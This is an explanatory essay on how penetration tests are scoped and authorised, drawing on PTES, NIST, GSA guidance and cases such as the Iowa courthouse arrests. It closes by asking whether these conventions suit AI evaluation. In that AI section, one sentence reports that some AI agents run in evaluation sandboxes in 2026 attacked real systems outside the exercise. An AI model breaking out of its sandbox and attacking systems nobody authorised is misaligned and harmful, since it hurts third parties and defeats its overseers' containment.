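# How Security Tests Are Scoped, and Whether the Same Rules Suit the Evaluation of AI Systems

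## What is settled before a security test begins?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses and demonstrate them to the owner. Without authorisation, the same act is a crime in most countries, so the client and tester write down beforehand what the tester may attack, how, when, and by whose permission. Security professionals have had published guidance on these agreements since at least 2003. Independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. AI testers have adopted much of the security vocabulary, but it is less clear how much of the associated practice suits AI testing.

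In March 2026 Forward Email, a company that forwards and stores mail for people with their own domain names, asked the Berlin firm Cure53 to look for ways into its service. Three testers spent ten days on the job that May. *Pentest-Report Forward Email Arch & Infrastructure 05.2026* (Heiderich, Larsson and Peraglie, 2026) describes the arrangement. Forward Email provided its source code and a list of priorities. The testers would review the server configuration and application code, try to get round the limits on password guessing, and compare the company's published privacy promises, such as keeping no logs, with the live configuration. They would study which components could take down the whole service if they failed, but would not try to take it down. The testers mostly read code and configuration, though they also confirmed flaws against the running service. They reported ten problems,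 two of them critical. One critical flaw let a stranger redeem someone else's invitation and get into another customer's domain.

Somebody had to settle all of that before the first tester logged on. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, reduce the planning to five questions, which in plain words are:

- What may the testers examine or attack, and what must they leave alone?
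- Who may carry out the test?
- What are the logistics, such as hours, contacts and the machines from which the attacks will come?
- How should the testers handle sensitive data?
- What happens if the testers cause an incident, or stumble on a real intruder?

Software that testers install can remain on a system after the test ends. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2024, describes a simulated attack on an infrastructure organisation. The attacking team first got in through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server. Another party had left it there during an earlier security assessment, and nobody had removed it, whether or not that party's contract covered cleanup.

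### Scope and rules of engagement

The scope of a test sets out which systems, questions and period the parties include and which they exclude. A target is a particular system, component or organisation that the tester has permission to test. The rules of engagement set the testing methods, hours, contacts, data handling and when to stop. An out-of-scope action is anything a tester does to a system or person that the agreement does not cover.

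The sharp distinction between scope and rules of engagement comes from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a handbook of advice pooled by experienced testers. Its section on preparation, *Pre-engagement Interactions*, defines scope as what the testers will test and rules of engagement as how they will test it. It recommends handling the two independently, even in separate meetings, because people get confused when they discuss everything at once.

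The line matters because there are two different ways to overstep. Alasjö and Barse (2025), in *Mullvad VPN Web Application Penetration Test*, report on a test of the website of Mullvad, a company that sells private internet connections. The test ran from 11 to 22 August 2025 and left out payment services and the backend interfaces behind the site. A tester who had probed the payment services, even with the most ordinary technique, would have attacked something that the agreement did not cover. At Forward Email the servers were in scope, and a tester who had flooded them with traffic would have hit a permitted target by a forbidden method. The second mistake is mostly a matter between tester and client. The first may involve somebody who never agreed to anything, since a website's payment system often belongs to another company. (Mullvad did get its backend looked at: X41 D-Sec's *Security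 Review Mullvad VPN AB* (2026) covers the interface and backend services, which two other consultants tested that October.)

Some contracts do not separate scope from rules of engagement, and older guidance did not either. *Guideline on Network Security Testing* (Wack, Tracy and Souppaya, 2003), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires formal permission before a penetration test because testers use tools and techniques that law, federal regulation or the organisation's own policy may restrict. It notes that this permission is often called "the rules of engagement" and lists nine things to include in it. The first is the network addresses that the testers will attack, which PTES treats as part of scope.

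In September 2008, NIST replaced its 2003 guide with one by Scarfone and colleagues. In the newer guide, the rules of engagement still include the target list, and they also authorise acts that the organisation's policies usually prohibit, such as attacks meant to compromise its machines. NIST wrote both guides for federal agencies, and private companies can choose whether to follow them. PTES is not perfectly consistent either. Its advice on stress-testing a service, and on which cover stories a tester may use to trick employees, is surely about method, yet it sits outside the part on rules of engagement. "Rules of engagement" can therefore mean the whole agreement in one contract and only part of it in another, so it is worth checking which meaning a contract uses.

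Permission to test is the document in which someone with authority over the targets allows the test. Under PTES, it states the scope and warns that testing may make systems unstable. Testing does not begin until the customer has signed it.

### Five kinds of security test

PTES warns that clients do not always know what they need tested. People also use the word "pentest" for several kinds of work, which differ in who sets the scope, how far the testers may improvise within it, and what anyone can conclude from the results.

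| Kind of test | Who sets the scope | How open-ended the work is | What the result claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | The owner, usually as a list of addresses | Barely: a tool looks for known flaws | These flaws may be present |
| Penetration test | Client and tester together | Fixed targets and dates, with latitude in the attack | These flaws are real, and an attacker could get this far with them |
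| Red-team exercise | Senior management, often without telling the defenders | Very: the team has a goal and chooses its route | The defenders did or did not notice and respond |
| Compliance audit | Largely the body that wrote the standard | Little: the auditor checks requirements | The organisation met these requirements when the auditor looked |
| Bug bounty | The company, in published rules | Very: anyone may look, often with no end date | Somebody found these flaws |

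Scarfone and colleagues explain that a scanner checks only whether a weakness might exist, whereas a penetration tester exploits the weakness to confirm it. Scanners raise many false alarms. They are also poor at combining several weaknesses to gain more access than any single one would give, which is the work that makes a penetration test expensive. PTES nevertheless advises that an organisation with an immature security programme will get more out of a good vulnerability analysis than out of a penetration test, and says that testers who look down on such work have forgotten what the client is paying for.

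The definition of a penetration test has shifted a little over the years. Wack and colleagues describe evaluators who work from their understanding of the system's design and implementation, while Scarfone and colleagues, writing later, describe evaluators who mimic real-world attacks. Threat-led tests take this focus on attackers furthest. They are penetration tests on live systems, based on intelligence about likely attackers and usually overseen by a regulator. Testers also start with different amounts of knowledge. In a black-box test they have only what an outsider has, in a grey-box test they have some inside information, and in a white-box test, as at Forward Email, they have full inside information.

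Wack and colleagues used "Red Teaming" for a penetration test that upper management has approved but the IT staff don't know about, and "Blue Teaming" for one the IT staff know about and consent to. Five years later, NIST's 2008 guide used the terms "covert" and "overt" testing instead. According to Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST summary of that guide, covert testing costs more and carries more risk, but it shows how secure the organisation is when nobody is expecting an attack. It does not find every vulnerability or test every control.

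Two exercises from 2026 illustrate the difference in claims. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA's teams took full control of the central accounts and permissions at both organisations. As penetration tests, the two would have had similar results, since the attackers succeeded both times. But the security staff at one organisation isolated affected machines within minutes, while those at the other noticed nothing until CISA told them. According to GRC Report, both organisations had asked for the exercise, and the defenders at the more alert one quarantined the team's first point of entry. CISA then switched to an "assumed breach", in which the attackers continue as though they had got inside unaided. A red team can change its plan this way because the exercise was always meant to test the defenders. The same change in an ordinary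 penetration test would require the parties to review their agreement again.

PTES treats compliance as a poor main goal for a penetration test because "compliance does not equal security". In its example, a firm commissions a test because the payment-card industry's rules require one. Getting at the card numbers is the secondary goal, and the primary goal is to show what such a breach would do to the business. This is fair, though testers wrote PTES and have an interest in more ambitious jobs. Radack points out that hands-on testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to catch weaknesses in policy and configuration, so an organisation that commissions only penetration tests will miss some of them.

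A bug bounty differs from other security tests because there is no individual contract. A company publishes rules and offers to pay anyone who follows them and reports a flaw. Researchers depend on a safe harbour, a promise by a company or in law not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within stated rules. Nobody knows how hard the participants looked, so a month without reports is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

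A clean result from the other kinds of test is also weak evidence of security. Wack and colleagues told organisations to assume they are vulnerable however well they score. Scarfone and colleagues called an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

The first thing to settle in an AI evaluation is whether it tests a model or a system. A model is the trained network. A system is the model with its prompts, filters, tools and interface, which is what a customer uses. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, and it usually adds safeguards, which are filters, classifiers and monitoring that block misuse. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model or system, and an outside evaluator is independent of the developer. An evaluator who puts dangerous questions to the finished product tests the model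 and its safeguards together. If the product refuses, the evaluator cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it came from the model or the safeguards, or what would happen if someone got past the filter.

Neither kind of test shows whether the company behind the model is careful. An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. The fullest account is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit in this sense includes both. Cure53 did verification as part of an ordinary security job when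 it compared Forward Email's privacy promises with its live configuration.

They argue for looking at the whole company because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance. They call it an abstraction error to test one component and draw a conclusion about the organisation. For instance, tests of public products will miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. Similarly, an evaluator can't learn by questioning a model how well the company protects the file that contains it from theft.

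Brundage and colleagues are advocates, and much of what they describe does not exist yet. They propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Their precedents for sharing secrets with outsiders include penetration testers, so people in the field already use the comparison with security testing.

Network scoping rules may not fully suit AI systems, because they rely on facts that testers take for granted. A network has addresses that can be listed, its machines have owners who can authorize a test, and the tester is a person who can read the list of exclusions and will answer for ignoring it. An AI developer can authorize tests of its own model and, like Forward Email, has secrets to protect and a service to keep running. But there is no equivalent list of everything a model might do when prompted. AI systems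 also change so often that Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks. The system under test can now also carry out attacks itself. Evaluators run AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, but in 2026 some of those agents attacked real systems outside the exercise.

Which of the scoping conventions, then, rest on features that AI systems share with computer networks, and which do not?

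## How is a penetration test scoped, step by step?

Most scoping conventions exist to prevent a particular failure, and an example shows which failure each one prevents. Tarn Freight is an invented haulage company with 250 employees. It has a website where customers book and track deliveries, an office network of 240 laptops and a few servers, and a mail service hosted by an outside provider. It has never bought a penetration test. Tarn and the testing firm it hires have to turn "please check our security" into a signed page that a tester can follow.

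PTES covers the whole process, and the NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues includes a template for rules of engagement. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, sets out the rules it applies to tests of its own systems in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024).

### Goals and the questionnaire

The testing firm first asks what would hurt the business. PTES suggests asking managers which data would create the greatest risk if someone exposed, corrupted or deleted it. Tarn's managers name the customer list, then, after some discussion, change their answer to the delivery instructions, because anyone who altered those could send a lorry full of televisions to the wrong warehouse. The goal of the test is now to find out whether an attacker can see or redirect another customer's deliveries. Without a goal like this, a tester could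 spend the whole budget listing missing software updates on machines that hardly matter.

Talking about goals can also reveal that the client has asked for the wrong test. PentesterLab's *Scoping a pentest* describes a client who wants a month-long red-team exercise but has unpatched machines everywhere and no barriers inside the network. Because a month of stealthy attack is an expensive way to find those weaknesses, it suggests five days of penetration testing instead, then five to ten days auditing the critical systems and the standard machine set-up.

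The next step is a questionnaire. Many of the questions in PTES are about how many internet addresses, web applications, login systems and pages there are, which helps in estimating how long the test will take. The questions for system administrators are meant to prevent damage. They cover which systems tend to crash, which belong to somebody else, how long a repair takes, and when anyone last restored a backup. Tarn's administrator answers that the mail servers belong to the provider, that some old controllers for the depot's conveyor belts are on the office network, and that nobody remembers restoring a backup. GSA requires the owner of a system to back it up before testing starts. Tarn backs up its systems too, and also tries restoring them.

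Firms differ on when they quote a price. Claranet, which sells tests to UK public bodies, quotes only after the client completes a scoping document, according to its *Service Definition Document* (2024). In PTES, the detailed scoping meeting often happens after the parties have signed a contract, and they should sign a non-disclosure agreement if it happens earlier. Claranet's order looks safer for a first-time buyer like Tarn, because a price quoted before scoping is mostly a guess.

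### The scoping meeting

The scoping meeting settles the list of targets. Tarn's head of IT objects to giving the tester a list at all, because a real attacker would not get one.

Testers often hear objections to a defined scope. PTES concedes that letting the tester find and attack the network unaided would be ideal if the law allowed it. In a 2006 argument on a penetration-testing mailing list, one contributor likened a defined scope to fraud. Arce (2006), in *Re: rules of engagement scope*, could not see the reasoning behind the comparison. Another participant pointed out that in some US states, exceeding the scope of someone's consent can itself be grounds for a fraud claim.

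Practitioners usually reply that a client can only permit attacks on what it controls. Thoropass' *Should Pentesters Report Out-of-Scope Findings?* points out that attackers do not read the statement of work, but still defends scope because it protects both parties. There is also a practical reason to give testers the list. GSA notes that an attacker may spend months or even years studying a system, while most tests last a few weeks. Without the list, Tarn's tester would spend paid days finding out what Tarn could have told them in a minute. GSA's standard is therefore the grey-box test, in which testers start with a network diagram and an account for each type of user.

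None of this justifies leaving out a system because testing it would be embarrassing. Netragard's *How to scope a penetration test the right way* recommends that the tester explain the risk of each exclusion the client wants. This seems the best answer to the head of IT's complaint, because the exclusions remain but the client understands their risks.

Some exclusions are necessary. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes a gas utility that hired a security firm to test its office network. The testers strayed into a part of the network directly connected to the system that controlled the pipelines. That system locked up, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours. Even mild techniques can harm such equipment. In another case, someone ran a ping sweep, which only checks each address for a machine, and a nine-foot robotic arm swung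 180 degrees. In a third, a ping sweep froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

Scarfone and colleagues therefore call for an "exclude list" that identifies each forbidden system by address and preferably also by name. Their example is a payroll database too important to risk. Tarn excludes its own payroll database and the conveyor controllers. It also excludes the mail servers, because the provider has not agreed to a test.

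Under most agreements, a machine that nobody thought to list is off limits. Praetorian, a US security firm, does the opposite when it continuously tests clients' internal networks. Its *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* puts every asset in scope unless the client lists it in an exclusion file. This rule covers forgotten servers that the usual one would miss, which is useful if those servers are the weak ones. But it would have been a bad rule for Tarn, the gas utility, because Tarn has never made a full inventory. Tarn chooses the usual rule.

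A list can still leave the boundary unclear. Zeltser's *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* gives the example of a test that excludes web applications, in which the tester finds a flaw in PHP, the language many such applications run in. The flaw could be classed as part of the application or part of the server. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the tester and the client's contact meet to settle such questions as they come up.

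### How budget sets depth

PTES illustrates pricing with a customer who wants 100 addresses tested for $100,000, or $1,000 each. If the customer instead wanted a test of one business-critical application at a single address, the same unit price would give a fee of only $1,000 for far more work than testing one of the 100 addresses. PTES warns that a firm that undercharges like this has a motive to do an incomplete job.

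At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, $100,000 buys about 67 days of testing. Divided among the 100 addresses, that is $1,000 each, or a little over five hours. That may be enough for machines that a scanner can mostly handle, but it is too little to examine a complicated booking system properly.

Tarn's testing firm therefore estimates in days. An experienced tester can often judge the time from similar jobs, and PTES advises others to reread the emails and scan logs from their firm's earlier tests. The first estimate is eight days for the booking site, six for the office network and one for a phishing exercise, each including time to write its share of the report. PTES adds 20% to any estimate, because a network segment may fail mid-test or a serious finding may lead to days of meetings with managers. This raises the total from 15 days to 18, at a cost of $27,000.

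Tarn has $18,000, which buys 12 days, ten for planned work and two as margin. The firm keeps the margin so that the first interruption doesn't cut into the testing, and looks for ways to shorten the work instead. If Tarn hands over the source code and a list of flaws it already knows about, the booking site will take six days rather than eight. The office laptops all have the same standard set-up, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest that scanning a small sample of similar machines can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands. Testing 20 laptops instead of 240 cuts the office network from six days to three, but the tester will probably miss a single laptop that someone has set up differently.

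If nothing goes wrong, the margin is left over. PTES calls it extremely unethical to bill for unworked time, so the tester should use the spare days for something useful, such as trying again to exploit a difficult flaw or showing Tarn's staff how the attacks worked.

### Writing the rules of engagement

Tarn and the testers begin the rules with the test's dates and hours. The test will run from 1 to 16 March 2027. A firm end date limits the bill and means that any attack on 17 March is not part of the test. GSA forbids testers to keep any foothold in a system after the test period ends.

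Restricting the hours of testing protects the people who use the system. Scarfone and colleagues suggest evenings for technical tests of a working site. Some testers think clients restrict hours too much. The conference slides *Shit my client consultant says* (McOmie and Ijaz) answer a request for night-time testing by noting that attackers keep no set hours and often prefer busy periods. A night-only test also would not show Tarn whether its daytime staff notice an attack. As a compromise, Tarn allows ordinary testing in office hours but delays anything that might crash the booking site until after 20:00, when an engineer is on call.

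Tarn also records the addresses the tester will work from, so its administrators can tell the test from a real attack in the same fortnight. The tester keeps a timed log of every command. If the booking site goes down, Tarn can use the log to help work out whether the test caused it.

The next clause covers forbidden methods. The usual one is denial of service, which means overwhelming a system until it stops working. GSA does not currently authorise denial-of-service tests without special approval. PTES recommends them for clients who worry about staying online, but on an identical copy of the system. Scarfone and colleagues caution that copies usually differ somewhat from the original, so a tester can miss flaws. Tarn has no copy of its system, so it bans these tests.

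The limits can be very specific. Praetorian's testers, for example, may try only one password per account per hour on the client's network accounts, presumably to avoid locking staff out. They need the client's explicit approval to create accounts, remove security software or use exploits that may corrupt a machine's memory. Requiring approval for such actions is useful because banning them completely can ruin a test. TrustedSec's *Apples, Pears, and Oranges* argues that clients can't judge how much flaws matter if testers refuse to exploit them, and TrustedSec's testers use controlled exploitation instead.

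#### Deceiving the staff

A phishing exercise needs a pretext, the false story in the email, and under PTES the client should approve each pretext in writing. In August 2024 the information security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent employees a phishing test about a fictional case of Ebola on campus. The health centre had to issue a denial the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). Lookout, a local news outlet, reported that the university's security chief apologised for causing unnecessary panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages.

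Oregon Health & Science University made a similar mistake when it tested its employees with an offer of up to $7,500 for COVID-related hardship. Associated Press' *OHSU apologizes for fake phishing test* reports that it too apologised. Both tests were mistakes even though they were realistic. The Oregon message imitated a real scam, and the Ebola simulation was based on a real incident, according to *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024), a note to Santa Cruz staff. A security team tends to ask whether a story will fool people, so somebody else should ask how it will affect the people it fools. At Tarn, the head of personnel does this, and rejects a message about redundancies but approves one about parking permits.

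#### Contacts and stop conditions

In 2018 two outside companies warned the US Democratic Party's national committee about a website that copied the login page of its voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that the committee contacted federal law enforcement and the company hosting the site suspended the account. The site turned out to be a security test by a contractor whom the party's Michigan branch had hired. The committee's security chief called the test unauthorised and said that anyone running a phishing exercise should notify the others concerned.

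Notice and a contact list would have prevented this. PTES recommends listing every tester, two technical contacts at each organisation involved and one senior manager at the customer, with two ways to reach each of them at any hour. Under CHECK, the scheme through which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves testing companies, one team leader is accountable for each test and can be contacted throughout, according to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*. The test can stay largely secret because few people need notice. Tarn tells the mail provider's security desk and one person at its own security desk, but doesn't warn the staff who will receive the phishing email.

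The parties must also agree when to stop testing, for example if there is an outage or signs of a real intruder. A tester who carries on while the client is looking for an intruder may confuse the search or spoil the evidence. GSA's testers must stop immediately if they find a reportable incident, and they need approval from the system's owner and its security officers to resume. Scarfone and colleagues note that in many cases only the work on the affected systems has to stop. Under PTES, testers who find traces of an earlier break-in should save their own logs and give them to the client, who can then separate the testers' actions from the intruder's.

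A tester may also need to stop after finding a flaw too dangerous to leave until the final report. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS) Penetration Testing Statement of Work Template*, a model for agencies that buy tests, requires the contractor to stop and notify the agency on finding a flaw that puts the system at imminent risk. Only the contracting officer can restart the work. Naming that person beforehand matters because a tester who is short of time and partway into a system is not the best judge of whether it is safe to continue.

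#### Meetings and repairs

PTES recommends a short daily meeting on plans, progress and problems. The meeting keeps the tester from continuing during an unplanned outage or major system change, and lets the client hear bad news early. For a month-long test, Scarfone and colleagues suggest weekly meetings, with daily written reports during the attacks.

GSA asks the system's owner to agree not to change the system, even to fix a newly reported flaw, until the test ends or the testers approve the change. Otherwise, the testers would be describing a system that no longer exists. But leaving a serious flaw open for two weeks would be reckless, so Tarn's version lets it fix urgent flaws immediately as long as it tells the tester.

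#### Protecting the findings

The findings show how to break into Tarn, so anyone who steals them doesn't have to find the weaknesses themselves. PTES requires encryption for sensitive messages, especially the final report. It notes that encrypted email leaves the subject line readable, and suggests asking the client which findings they would rather hear aloud than see in writing. Testers' own computers are targets too. McGrew (2017), in *Protecting Pentests*, points to flaws in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, that let an attacker write files onto the tester's machine. A firm that keeps old clients' findings on its laptops puts all of those clients at risk, so PTES has testers clean their machines after each job.

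### Proving access without taking the data

If the tester copied Tarn's customer records, the testing firm would hold private data it shouldn't have, and Tarn would have suffered the breach it was trying to prevent. Yet the tester would seem to need copies to prove that outsiders can read the records.

Testers can avoid this in several ways. PTES suggests a screenshot showing how the database is organised and who has permission to read it. Its *Post Exploitation* section, which covers what testers do after gaining access, also suggests giving the number of records and the names of files. If the law regulates the data, testers should not download it to their own machines. SANS, a security training institute, suggests planting sample records for the tester to find.

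A planted record is better evidence than a list of permissions, because the tester can prove access by reporting what the record contains. It has to sit among the real records, behind the same protections. Tarn creates two fictitious customers and gives the tester the login of one. The other customer has a delivery booked, with a random phrase in the instructions. Quoting the phrase would show that one customer can read another's deliveries, and changing it would show that an attacker could redirect the lorry.

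PTES lets testers use passwords and other personal data they come across to get further into a network, but only under three conditions. The client's computer use policy must state that the client owns the systems and the data on them, the policy must state that connecting a machine to the network means consenting to a search of it, and the client must have confirmation that all employees have read and understood the policy. Testers leave passwords out of the report or mask them so heavily that no reader could reconstruct them. Once the client accepts the report, the testers destroy the data they gathered and prove that they did.

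PTES makes one exception to the client's control. If testers find illegal material such as child abuse images, they notify law enforcement first and the client second, and take no direction from the client.

### The signed page

Scarfone and colleagues want at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management to sign the rules. At GSA, the system's owner, its security officer, the test lead and the testers sign, and then the chief information security officer's office must approve. Signatures prevent managers from claiming after an outage that they weren't told of the risk. Under PTES, the customer also agrees not to hold the tester liable for crashes. The signatures are useful only if the signers have authority over the targets.

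Tarn's finished page looks like this. The names and telephone numbers are in an annex.

| Clause | What Tarn Freight and the testing firm agree |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether an outsider, an ordinary customer or someone in control of one staff laptop can see or redirect another customer's deliveries |
| Targets | Booking site (203.0.113.20); on the office network, the file server, the delivery database and 20 sample laptops, with addresses in the annex |
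| Exclusions | Payroll database; conveyor controllers; the mail provider's servers; anything else not on the target list |
| Access | Source code, list of known flaws, login for one fictitious customer, one staff laptop |
| Dates | 1 to 16 March 2027: ten working days of testing and two in reserve |
| Hours | 08:00 to 18:00; after 20:00 for anything that might crash the booking site |
| Tester's addresses | 198.51.100.7 and 198.51.100.8 |
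| Forbidden | Denial of service; changes to real bookings; more than one password guess per account per hour; altering logs |
| Ask first | Creating accounts; switching off security software; exploits that may crash a machine |
| Phishing | One email about parking permits to 60 office staff; the head of personnel has approved the text |
| Contacts | Two technical staff and one director at Tarn, the test lead and the tester, all reachable day and night |
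| Stop if | A target fails, signs of a real intruder appear, or the tester finds a hole that puts customers at immediate risk |
| Restart | Only when Tarn's head of IT agrees in writing |
| Meetings | 15 minutes at 09:00 each working day |
| Repairs | None to the targets during the test, except urgent ones that Tarn reports to the tester |
| Data | No copying of real customer records; encrypt all findings; destroy them once Tarn accepts the report, with proof |
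| Price | $18,000, including the report and one retest if Tarn asks by 30 April |
| Extra work | $190 an hour, after both sides sign a new statement of work |
| Signatures | Tarn's managing director and head of IT; the test lead and the tester |

### Changes during the test

By the second week the tester has found two serious flaws. The head of IT is delighted and asks whether the tester could also take a quick look at the new app for drivers.

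This is scope creep, the gradual growth of a job beyond what the parties agreed, and PTES describes it as one of the most efficient ways to put a testing firm out of business. The obvious harm is unpaid work. Free retests are a common source because a customer may delay both the retest and the final payment, which is why Tarn's page sets a deadline for requesting one. Informal additions also leave no good record of who asked for what, and the permission to test covers only the targets in the original agreement. PTES therefore recommends that both sides sign a new statement of work, which sets out the tasks and hours, before any extra work begins.

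GSA's template is stricter about who can request extra work. The official who deals with the contractor day to day cannot change the contract. If the contractor does extra work at that official's request without prior written authorisation from the contracting officer, it does so at its own risk, and the government will refuse the invoice.

The tester could offer to look at the drivers' app for free, using the two reserve days, but would still need permission. Scarfone and colleagues allow departures from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or whoever is in charge. The managing director and head of IT sign a one-paragraph addition that names the app and its server, and the tester starts on the app the next morning.

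Sometimes the tester wants to go beyond the agreed scope. While reading public records about Tarn's website, the tester notices what looks like an old copy of the booking site at an address that isn't on the list. Thoropass says most testers face this situation more often than they admit, and questions the instinct to dismiss such a find as out of scope and somebody else's problem. The machine at that address may be the easiest way into the company, but it may also belong to a web designer Tarn stopped paying in 2022, so the tester reports the address at the morning meeting and leaves the machine alone.

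## Who can authorise a test, and what protects the tester?

Tarn's tester left the stray copy of the booking site alone because Tarn might not own the machine it was on. If the machine belongs to the web designer, attacking it could be a crime even if Tarn's directors authorise the attack in writing.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers people who get into a computer "without authorization" and people who exceed the access they are authorised to have. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to get access that one knows to be unauthorised. Anyone who does not control access to a computer needs consent from somebody who does. A tester and a thief may run the same tool against the same login page, so the legal difference between them is mostly whether somebody with authority consented. Parliament passed the 1990 Act without a defence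 for good-faith research, which makes written consent even more important to British testers.

### Consent covers only what the client controls

PTES has testers check that the customer owns every target before they attack it. The targets include the mail server, the firewall, the hardware under the website and the server that translates the site's domain name into an address. A tester who skips this check may break into a machine and then discover that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency.

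Many companies rent some of their systems, and under PTES a client's permission does not extend to its suppliers. The tester needs separate permission from each supplier whose systems are among the targets. Cloud companies require the most care because one physical disk may hold the data of several organisations, often with weak barriers between them, so a flaw the tester finds for one customer may expose the others. PTES therefore says the tester should get the cloud company's explicit permission and a direct contact in its security team. It gives the example of Amazon, whose customers had to fill in an online form and wait for approval before scanning anything on its cloud. The permission-to-test document should include any such approval.

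An internet provider may restrict testing in its terms, even if it owns none of the targets, and may block traffic that looks malicious. A security company that monitors the client's network needs to be told if the tester will attack equipment the security company owns. PTES allows the tester to withhold this notice when the test is meant to measure how quickly that company responds.

The tester also has to find out which country each server is in, since laws differ. PTES tells individual testers to check the law themselves rather than rely on their firm's lawyers, because the tester will have to answer for any breach. This is a lot to ask of someone trained in computers, but if the permission proves inadequate, the police arrest the person on the premises, as happened to two testers in Iowa.

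### The Iowa courthouse case

Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test its courts in 2015 and again in 2019. The 2019 job covered buildings as well as computers, and Coalfire assigned it to Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. The most detailed account is their *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is one side's filing in a lawsuit, though it relies heavily on footage from police body cameras.

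According to the filing, the rules of engagement listed the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel among the sites for "physical attacks", which included picking locks. The testers could work "during the day and evening", and the court administration did not want local police to know in advance. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reports that the contract also let them impersonate staff and follow employees through doors. They could not force doors open or subvert alarms. Court administration officials signed a letter of authorisation for the pair to show anyone who stopped them.

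The testers got into the state's judicial building in Des Moines and left a business card there, and an employee congratulated them the next morning. That night they went to Adel, where they found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it so that it locked, then opened the latch with a plastic cutting board. When the alarm went off, they waited for the police.

Six officers came, and the testers handed over the letter. A sergeant telephoned one of the officials who had signed it, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. The sergeant told his colleagues that the testers were "good to go". Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. Within about ten minutes, his deputies had arrested them.

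DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bond from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said nobody had told her the state had hired them, and that she would otherwise have considered releasing them without bond.

The sheriff had reasons beyond ownership. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he considered the use of the cutting board a breach of the rule against forcing doors, and he said the testers had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another reportedly said he did not believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building", according to Associated Press (2019). That seems inconsistent with the rules of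 engagement, which mention picking locks.

The Iowa Supreme Court commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. In October, Associated Press (2019) reported the firm's findings that the contract was ambiguous, that the parties had misunderstood each other about testing buildings after hours, and that neither side had acted deceptively. The greatest problem was that they had not considered the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses. The state appeared to have authority over the areas it oversees, but the investigators could not tell whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The state's permission may therefore not have covered the corridors. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had not known that the state owned some things and the county others.

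Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and the two sides settled six years later. Diaz (2026), the testers' lawyer, writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the defendants will pay $600,000 in return for dismissal of the case. He adds that the testers could not hold their client, the state's judicial branch, to account in court because the legislature had given it immunity.

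*De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) describes the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. This goes a little too far, because a settlement ends litigation without deciding whether a state body can authorise a break-in at a county building.

After the arrests, Iowa's chief justice banned break-ins and after-hours entry in security tests of courthouses. He also ordered a lawyer to review every contract and told court administrators to confer with local officials. Talking to local officials was the better remedy, since it would have revealed the disagreement about the building before the test began. The ban on after-hours entry mainly prevents a kind of test that had just worked. De Mercurio and Wynn say they got into every building they tried, often by trivial means.

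McAndrew expected Coalfire to insist in future that police be told in advance about tests of public bodies. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing firm, put more of the blame on companies like Coalfire, which he said should teach clients about such pitfalls. He suggested asking the client whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. This seems right, because nobody had signed for the county, even though the letter was genuine and one of the officials who had signed it vouched for the testers that night.

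### Standing permission for strangers

A company that wants anyone in the world to look for flaws can't practically sign an authorisation for each tester. It can instead publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what strangers may test and how they should report what they find. The policy's safe harbour, in which the company declares good-faith research to be authorised, replaces the signed authorisation. A bug bounty also pays testers for the flaws they report.

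HackerOne runs these programmes for other organisations and supplies a standard text, which new programmes use by default. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a good text does not let the company be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection retroactively. Without the second safeguard, a company could invite research and then disown the researcher if the results were embarrassing.

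Large companies also write their own policies on security testing. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research carried out in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM. OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report security flaws in its systems and runs a bounty programme for these reports.

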